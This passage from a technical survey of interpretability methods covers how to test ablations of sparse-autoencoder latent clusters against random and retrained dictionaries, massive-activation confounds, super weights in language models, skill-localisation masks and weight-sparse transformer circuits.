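If several latents carry the same concept, removing them together should have less effect than the sum of removing them separately. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured this in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the genes active in a cell instead of words. For three latents A, B and C, the ratio is

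R = |effect of removing A, B and C| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|)

where each effect is the standardised change in a latent in a later layer. A ratio of 1 means that the effects simply add up. In an earlier study, Kendiukhov had found a median ratio of 0.74 for pairs of latents related to the same biological process. For seven groups of three, the average was 0.59. Once two latents were gone, removing the third added almost nothing in most groups. Across 5,000 affected targets, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in only 0.14%.

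Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but the word can mislead because true backups give ratios far above 1. In the earlier example of parts A and B, the separate losses were 0.1 each and the joint loss was 3.5, a ratio of 17.5. Geneformer has almost no ratios above 1, which is evidence against backups of this kind in the model.

A low ratio can also occur when latents activate one another in a chain. The latents in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the first may partly activate the second, and the second the third. In a perfect chain, removing any one latent has the same effect as removing all three, so the ratio is 1/3 even though every latent is necessary. Another group mixed latents from two different processes and had a ratio of 0.56, so the overlap isn't specific to latents with the same label. Eight groups from one model are too little evidence to expect the same numbers in language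 models.

Latents in a group can also work against each other. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the latents high in both rankings, the share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 latents and fell to 10% with all 126. The last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so a larger cluster is not always a safer choice for an ablation.

### How to read the results

An explanation gets its best result when removing the group has a large effect and removing the controls has little. This means the model needs something in the group on the tested prompts. The raw size of the effect is a safer measure than its size in standard deviations of the controls. Removing Xu's two OLMo clusters raised the loss by 1.85 and 1.44, but the larger increase was only 1.8 standard deviations above its controls and the smaller was 36, because the smaller was measured on natural text, where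 the controls varied much less. The next steps are to measure how much the removal harms other tasks and to test whether each member of the group adds anything once its substitutes are removed.

If removing the controls also does a lot of damage, the model may be fragile at that point. Removing 25 chosen heads from Pythia raised the loss on random patterns by 2.69, but removing 25 random heads from the same layers raised it by 1.47, so over half of the damage did not depend on which heads were chosen. A smaller cluster or a gentler replacement value might separate the cluster from the controls more clearly. A swap might also help, since swapping random groups can easily destroy an answer but rarely produces the right new one.

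A null result is the hardest to interpret. The model may not use the cluster, but backup components could also have taken over its role, members with opposite effects could have cancelled out, or the researchers could have ablated the wrong token position. The measure may also be too coarse. Tiwari and colleagues saw no flipped answers in two of twelve categories of statement, perhaps because the model was too confident for a small ablation to change its answer. Measuring logit differences and holding later layers fixed can rule out some of these explanations. If the effect is still no larger than in the controls, the claim that the cluster causes the behaviour is probably wrong.

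If removing a cluster improves the model's predictions, that counts against the claim that the model relies on the cluster to get the answer right. It doesn't show that the cluster has no function, because some parts of a model suppress the right answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. Controls are essential here too, because removing random heads slightly lowered the loss on average in all three of Xu's tests on natural text. Removing OLMoE's 22 heads lowered it far more, which suggests that they do something distinctive, even if it isn't what a circuit for good predictions would do.

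## Checking cluster results against random and retrained dictionaries

Comparing a cluster with random groups of latents from the same dictionary can show that the cluster stands out within that dictionary, but not that the dictionary is any good. Even if none of its latents corresponded to a real concept, removing some of them would do more damage than removing others, so a researcher who searched long enough would find a group that looked special.

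### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with one part held at or near random values. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE, and compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: every latent keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it.
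- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that decide which inputs activate a latent stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The random baselines and the fully trained SAEs have close headline scores: 0.87 and 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. If these scores rewarded finding the model's real concepts, the trained SAEs should win easily. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can tell from a latent's label which texts activate it. The probes read a single latent, and the causal editing score comes from RAVEL, the benchmark with the Paris and Tokyo example.

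These baseline scores come from more than one baseline. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that limits the average number of active latents per token, here to 160.

| Measure | Trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
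| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing. Neither matched the trained SAE on both tasks.

The editing scores also need a different baseline. They average whether the target attribute changed and whether the other attributes stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One of the Llama 3 8B dictionaries explained none of the variance and probed at exactly chance level, but still scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is a real success. In Llama and in a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there are uninformative.

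The soft-frozen decoder edits as well as the trained SAE, but its directions are not fully random. Training can move each one until its cosine similarity to its random starting point falls to 0.8, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could bring each latent much closer to a real concept than chance would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. This movement therefore probably doesn't fully explain the result, though 0.31 is still far above chance.

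The probing result is better supported. With tens of thousands of random directions, some latent will track almost any concept by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and found that two single scores for one-latent probing must differ by 0.035 before the difference means much. The gap in the table is only 0.029. Trained dictionaries are still usually better, though often not by much. Averaging over seeds makes smaller differences easier to detect, and across all their models and layers Korznikov and colleagues found the trained SAEs significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

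The five-latent row is the most relevant to clusters. Korznikov and colleagues think the small gaps, 3.0% to 7.9% depending on the model and SAE type, are evidence against the possibility that SAEs capture concepts in groups of latents even if single latents are meaningless. However, the gap in the table grows from 0.029 with one latent to 0.052 with five, and Chanin's threshold for five latents is only 0.012, so trained dictionaries seem to gain more from grouping. Either way, five latents with random directions can identify a concept about 80% of the time, so finding a group that signals a concept is weak evidence that the dictionary has captured it.

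Counting the latents that affect the output is no more reliable. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), 328 latents of a trained SAE had an estimated effect above a fixed threshold. The count was 225 with a random decoder and rose to 3,040 with a random encoder, because a random encoder activates nearly every latent.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They did not test transcoders, so the numbers may not apply to attribution graphs.

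### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, matching numbers that researchers don't know for a real model. For each true direction, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity.

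When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%.

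The SAEs found mainly the most frequent directions, so 7–9% understates how much of the data they captured. In this test, the most frequent 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity. A cluster for a frequent concept may therefore be reasonably reliable, but one for a rare concept, such as a particular kind of deception, is much more doubtful.

The recovery rate also depends on the test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and made some depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". It used F1, which combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of true cases found, to score how well each latent's activity matched that of its closest true direction. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries, had the highest F1 among the SAEs, at about 0.88, while supervised classifiers reached 0.974. But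 when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same artificial data, Matryoshka had the lowest similarity to the true directions. The two teams used different training settings and measures, so neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing an SAE type.

A latent can also have the right direction but no causal effect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ablated latents whose cosine similarity with a true direction was at least 0.90. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 77% of them were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing, compared with 9% in a well-trained SAE. Clusters built only from decoder directions may therefore include latents that never take part in the computation.

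### Scores that do separate trained from untrained

Researchers who work on SAEs have largely accepted that the standard scores are weak. Chanin cites the random baselines and treats the audit as complementary to them. On artificial data, probing scores rose with the true quality of an SAE but levelled off early. Accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

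Chanin found worse results for two scores that ablate groups of latents and measure the damage to a probe. One, spurious correlation removal, ablates the latents linked to an unwanted concept and checks whether a biased probe becomes less biased. With groups of ten latents, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With groups of 500, better dictionaries tended to score lower. Chanin recommends dropping both scores.

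A related test uses a random model instead of a random dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for Pythia models with random weights, and finds that the interpretability scores are often similar. According to a forum answer in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted an earlier version of this result but thought the automatic labelling method partly explained it. The report is second-hand, but the explanation is plausible because a label such as "the word 'the'" can be accurate even for a network that has learned nothing.

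Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found two measures that reliably separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. They studied image models and used photos that people had labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". Their first measure builds a group of latents for each attribute:

1. Pick the latent whose activity best matches the attribute's labels.
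2. Set aside the labelled images it has already covered.
3. Pick the latent that best matches the rest, and count the group as active if any member is active.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the group's F1.

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. Latent A is active on 60 of them and on nothing else, so its F1 is 0.75. Latent B is active on 35 of the remaining 40 and on 5 other images. Predicting a striped belly whenever either latent is active gives an F1 of 0.95. A large dictionary has more latents to choose from, so more of them match the concept by chance. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

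The second measure uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. The group for stripes, for example, should switch on when an edit adds stripes and off when an edit removes them. Larger dictionaries tended to do better on the first measure and worse on the second, which suggests that some of the extra matches were coincidental.

These measures suit clusters well because they score groups. However, an SAE with all its weights untrained is a weaker baseline than those of Korznikov and colleagues, which learn everything except the frozen part. It would be useful to know whether the two measures also distinguish a trained SAE from one with a frozen decoder.

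### Retraining with another seed

Training the same SAE again from different random starting weights gives a different dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether an ablation in one dictionary has an equivalent in the other. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired each sampled latent with its closest counterpart in every other SAE by decoder direction. The next step was to ablate each latent and its counterpart separately and compute

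error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where δ is the change in the model's output from the first ablation, δ′ is the change from the second, and the sums run over images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second ablation with exactly the right effect at half the size would just pass.

Li also tried replacing the counterpart with several latents, in case the second dictionary had split the concept among them. One replacement was a sum of up to eight latents, and the other was a fitted weighted sum of all the latents in the dictionary. The table gives the number of passes out of 2,560 pairs.

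| Setting | Active latents per token | Counterpart | Up to eight latents | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

The pass rate ranged from 12% to 70% and was higher where fewer latents were active, but three settings are too few to show that sparsity is the reason. Allowing several latents barely raised the pass rate, so feature splitting explains few of the failures.

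No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, out of 3,200 in each setting. That sounds like a strong answer to Korznikov and colleagues, but the test makes it almost inevitable. Li shows that the error at the edited layer, before the rest of the model runs, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely the two latents' activity agrees across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever r is, the error can't be 0.25 or less unless cρ is at least 0.87, and random directions come nowhere near that.

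The formula also shows why a pair with similar directions can still fail. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.90 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, so the pair fails. When Li copied an SAE and shuffled which activity went with which direction, every c was 1 and none of the 640 pairs passed. The formula needs no computation beyond the edited layer, and it mispredicted the full test's outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

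Li replaces latents individually, so it remains unclear whether whole clusters carry over better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives some reason to expect that they do. It reports that single latents often fail to reappear with a new seed, but the spaces spanned by groups of latents largely reappear. A cluster could therefore be reproducible even if most of its members are not.

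### Very large activations

Sometimes the latents with the largest ablation effects are the least reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raised the model's cross-entropy. An average of 47 of the top 50 latents in GPT-2 had no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

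They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These activations create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention but contribute little content. In the middle layers Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

An SAE can rebuild this component in many ways. In a two-dimensional example where PC1 is the first axis and the activation is (10, 0), one latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reproduces the activation exactly. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with strength 10, also reproduce it exactly, because their second entries cancel. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so training does little to favor the single latent, and an SAE trained with another seed may use a pair that cancels along some other axis. Removing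 the latent with direction (0.5, 0.87) leaves (5, −8.7), which halves the PC1 signal and adds a large signal on the second axis that the intact activation did not contain. This is another case of spoofing, and it makes the latent look very important.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by splitting each latent's contribution into its PC1 part and the rest, and removing them separately. These are the increases in cross-entropy for the top 50 latents in Qwen 2.5 7B:

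| Ablation | Whole contribution | PC1 part only | The rest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent at a time, effects added up | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All 50 together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

When the latents are removed one at a time, almost all the damage comes from breaking the cancellation. Removing them together takes out many of the cancelling parts at once, and most of the damage then comes from losing PC1. The total effects don't show this difference. The joint effect divided by the sum of the separate effects is about 16 for the PC1 part and 0.4 for the rest, but 1.03 overall, which is close to the 1 expected from 50 independent latents.

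PC1 also inflates reconstruction scores. If PC1 accounts for a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. The Qwen SAEs left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside PC1.

One simple remedy is to remove PC1 before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match in another seed from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Another is to keep the existing SAE and drop from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes at most 4% of latents and works about as well, with 77.5–96% of the top 50 matched. However, the remaining effects are smaller. In GPT-2, the average effect of a top-50 latent fell from 0.097 to 0.013.

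The corrected ranking also gives better interventions. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and changed them to try to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen. After they dropped the latents aligned with PC1, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, which is still poor for GPT-2 and Qwen.

SAEs trained with a penalty on the latents' strengths mostly avoid this problem, because the penalty in the example above would be larger for the pair, with a total strength of 20, than for the single latent, with a strength of 10. Gemma 2 models had highly reproducible top latents even without a correction. This is reassuring for the joint ablations of Hoang and colleagues and of Tiwari and colleagues, who both used Gemma 2. The replacement value also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 latent's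 positive values with other positive values of the same latent instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 latents had a match without any other correction.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, especially since it can change which latents belong in the cluster:

1. Measure how much of the variance lies along PC1. If it is most of it, drop the latents aligned with PC1, form the cluster again and repeat the ablation. For a cluster that still contains such latents, remove the PC1 part and the rest separately.
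2. Train at least one more dictionary with a new seed. Find the latents, or the weighted sum of latents, that best reproduce the cluster's total contribution at the edited layer. If the fit is good on new inputs, ablate both and compare the model's outputs. Li's error formula extends naturally to whole clusters, although Li tested it only on single latents.
3. Train the frozen baselines on the same data and repeat the whole procedure on them, including the search for the cluster. Each dictionary took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one GPU.

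If a cluster only ties with a frozen baseline, its score is worthless as evidence, but the cluster might still pass a stricter test. An evaluator should stop trusting the cluster if it fails the second step, meaning that even a fitted combination of latents from a retrained dictionary can't reproduce the effect of removing it. The original ablation did change the model, but the evaluator can't attribute the cluster to the model as a concept, because it is a product of one dictionary training run.

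## Finding and testing a few individual weights

Like neurons, weights are part of the model, so an explanation based on them needs no separate dictionary. But researchers still have to find the few that matter among millions or billions, and show that they matter specifically for the behaviour in question rather than for everything the model does.

### Super weights

In the most extreme cases, removing one weight can wreck a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero. The model's average score on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so the damaged model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among 1,211 tokens. When they instead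 removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, the average score fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

Their search for super weights concentrates on the second matrix of each MLP, which turns the neurons' activations into an output for the residual stream. For token i, entry j of that output is

Y(i,j) = Σ X(i,k)·W(j,k), summed over all neurons k

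where X(i,k) is the activation of neuron k. If one activation and one weight are both far larger than the rest, their product dominates the sum, and Y(i,j) ≈ X(i,k)·W(j,k). The researchers therefore run one prompt through the model and look for a layer where both the inputs and the outputs of this matrix have a spike. In layer 2 of Llama-7B, the input spike is at neuron 7,003 and the output spike is at entry 3,968, which together identify the weight W(3968, 7003). They remove that weight and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the highest number was six.

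The output spikes are the same massive activations that distort rankings of SAE latents. Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the spike by 75%. To find out how much of the damage came from losing the spike, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the spike by hand. The average score rose to about 50%, recovering roughly 42% of the loss. But two of the seven scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error because perplexity was still 721. On the other five tests, the model recovered about 31% of the loss. By either estimate, the super weight must also act through something other than this spike.

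Without its super weight, the model shifts towards predicting common function words and punctuation. The intact model completes "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" with 81.4% probability. After removal, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

### Spikes or size?

Yu and colleagues used a single prompt, so the spikes might have depended on that prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked this by running 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B. Nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages. The next most frequent position did so in 63.3% of them, and only 58 positions appeared at all. The spikes therefore seem to be a stable property of the model, at least on this kind of text.

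They then set the published super weights of five models to zero. The quiz in the table, ARC-Easy, has science questions with four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
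| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold and its accuracy fell almost to chance. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose even more in relative terms, but it still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly. The quiz only requires the model to give the right answer a lower perplexity than three wrong ones, which a model can do even if it is very bad at producing text. Subramanian and colleagues also suggest that a larger model has more spare capacity. A simpler explanation may be that this test removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B.

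For five further models, Subramanian and colleagues chose two weights by size alone. Setting these to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.2% and accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), so a large weight is not necessarily important.

They also conclude that the damage from removing super weights is not universal, but the experiment can't establish this because it changed the models and the selection method at the same time. Research on quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, provides some indirect evidence that the selection method was at fault. *Float8@2bits* (2026) uses the spike method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the five models, to decide which matrices need extra precision. This suggests that the model does have super weights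 and that ranking by size missed them, although giving a matrix extra precision doesn't show that the model fails without one of its weights.

A weight's size may still be useful when compared with the sizes of neighbouring weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) flags any matrix column whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the column's median. This rule finds the published super weights of three Llama models without running the models on any text.

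### Training only the important weights

If a handful of weights matter so much, training only those weights might be an efficient way to teach a model a task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with the quiz, keeping every other weight fixed. These are the results for OLMo-1B:

| What they trained | Numbers trained | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| Top super weight positions | 100 | 25.30% |
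| Top super weight positions | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random positions in the same type of matrix | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| A low-rank update to the same type of matrix | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

The low-rank update (LoRA) learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original matrix, so it changes every entry a little. Training the super weight positions reduced the model to guessing, and did the same to OLMo-7B. Training an equal number of random positions improved on the untrained model, so training so few weights can't explain the collapse.

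The random control is a good idea, but it was run only once, on one model. It is also unclear which weights the other runs trained. According to the paper's methods section, the researchers ranked positions by size, but according to its limitations section, they used activation spikes. Only 58 positions produced the largest spikes, so most of the 4,096 were probably just large weights. All the runs also used the same learning rate. Direct training changed the selected weights by 8.2% on average and by up to 31%, and smaller steps might have done less harm.

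The removal results matter more than the training results for judging explanations. The model needs a super weight to predict "her" after "The princess lost", "Austin" for the Dallas question or "Mary" in an IOI sentence, so the weight would pass a necessity test for any of these behaviours without explaining any of them. Its "net" score, the measure used by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, would be close to zero, which would make the problem visible.

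Super weights can also spoil a keep-only test. An explanation might name every weight specific to a behaviour and still fail because the test removed a super weight that the whole model relies on. It seems sensible to leave known super weights intact in both tests and to state their presence as an assumption of the explanation.

### Learned masks and skill grafting

To find weights that are specific to a task, researchers can't try every subset, so they often train a mask. A mask assigns each weight a 1 (selected) or a 0 (not selected). Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used masks to locate what a model learns in fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They combine the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

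θ(grafted) = γ·θ(fine-tuned) + (1 − γ)·θ(pre-trained)

Here θ is the value of a weight and γ is its entry in the mask. Grafting gives each selected weight its fine-tuned value and resets every other weight to its pre-trained value.

Gradient descent can't train a number that jumps between 0 and 1, so the researchers let each weight's selection depend on σ(s), where s can be any number and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. They adjust s to reduce the grafted model's error on the task while keeping both sets of weights fixed. The mask starts with the weights that moved most during fine-tuning, and training changes few of its entries because it lasts only 100 steps. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) limits the mask's size more directly by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of all the σ(s). The two approaches gave similar accuracy on language tasks.

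Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks. With the larger training sets, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task they tested. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned one 92.3%. On QNLI, a task about whether a passage answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned one 88.0%. The grafted model therefore kept 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but guessing would give 50%. It kept (84.7 − 50)/(88.0 − 50) = 91% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy above guessing.

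Grafts of the same size did much worse when the researchers chose the weights at random or chose those that changed most during fine-tuning. Picking the weights that changed most is therefore not the best way to find the ones that matter for the skill, just as a model's largest weights are not always its super weights.

These few weights are sufficient only if the rest of the pre-trained model stays in place. When the researchers set the unselected weights to zero, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed to capture any skill. The mask therefore supports a claim about what fine-tuning added, but it doesn't show that 8,500 weights can classify a film review by themselves.

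The grafted model also differs from the fine-tuned one in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the two models gave the same answer for about 89% of test examples. The grafted model was much less overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3.6 percentage points instead of 13.2. When Panigrahi and colleagues tested both models on very different kinds of text, the grafted one sometimes scored about five points higher. They see these differences as advantages, which they are for a user, but the differences also mean that the mask doesn't fully explain what the fine-tuned model does.

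Whether a skill is confined to a few weights depends partly on how the model learned it, so a small mask may not exist. The main results come from models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, a more common training method, the researchers found small grafts that worked well only when they added a penalty on how far the weights moved during fine-tuning.

The best evidence for specificity comes from a model they fine-tuned on eight tasks at once. They trained a separate mask for each task, and the masks overlapped very little. Grafting one task's weights mostly helped with that task and a few similar ones, such as a task using another set of reviews. In this case AdamW also produced task-specific masks, perhaps because learning several tasks together leads a model to separate them. Unlike the super weight positions, a task's selected weights could be trained alone.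 Starting from the pre-trained model, training only the weights in the QNLI mask reached 87.4%.

Grafting tests whether the selected weights are sufficient. The matching test for necessity resets those weights in the fine-tuned model to their pre-trained values, as Arora and colleagues did with Llama.

### Transformers trained to have small circuits

In an ordinary model, even the smallest circuit that a mask can find may be too large for a person to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) addressed this by changing how the model is trained. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number kept until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which makes the model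 less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over nodes. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The mask multiplies each node's activation by 1 or 0, depending on whether a trained number τ is above or below zero. Since this step has no useful gradient, training uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. It minimises

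task loss + c·(number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly to favour small circuits. Deleted nodes take their average activation over the training text. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

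Gao and colleagues found that the model still did the task when they kept only the circuit, and that performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. The first result is partly built into the method, because the mask is trained to find nodes that do well under exactly this ablation. They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores after finding it, which helps it somewhat. The removal test is better evidence because the mask was not trained to pass it.

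The researchers also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. In the circuit, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and more often as the signal weakened. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made it close too many. Long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which may therefore use a similar method. These predictions are more convincing than the loss scores because the researchers tested them on the model with nothing removed.

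The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple functions that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second test, involving colons and new lines, worked less well.

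### When a mask finds the wrong circuit

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main result on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the next word counted as correct was "is" instead of "he" after a sentence about a man, and "when" instead of "she" after one about a woman. There is no reason for the model to compute this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. A small and accurate circuit can therefore be a product of the search.

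Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him". Drori trained the masks only on sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, a circuit can get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. If both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it must mostly use the first rule. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences. These circuits wrongly used the second rule, which tests on mixed-gender sentences could not have revealed.

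Drori also compared what nodes do before and after pruning. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original. In another case, the original attention head attended to the name in the sentence, while the pruned head attended equally to every token and produced the same answer in a different way.

Most of these experiments used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori thinks mean ablation might give more faithful circuits, though they would have around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The final normalisation step may also make the circuits less faithful, because it amplifies the weak signal left after most nodes are removed. Holding its scaling at the original values made the circuits larger, and on sentences with two names of the same gender, they did better in one model and worse in another. A reply to Drori's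 post points out that a search can remove important parts whose effects happen to cancel, which is one reason learned masks can fail under worst-case ablation.

### Describing when a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) start from a weight instead of a behaviour and look for a short description of the contexts where the weight matters. They set one MLP weight to zero and record how much the prediction changes at each token. From the contexts with the largest changes, a language model generates 100 candidate rules as short programs. A rule might check whether the current token is in a list of numbers, or whether a word follows a quotation mark.

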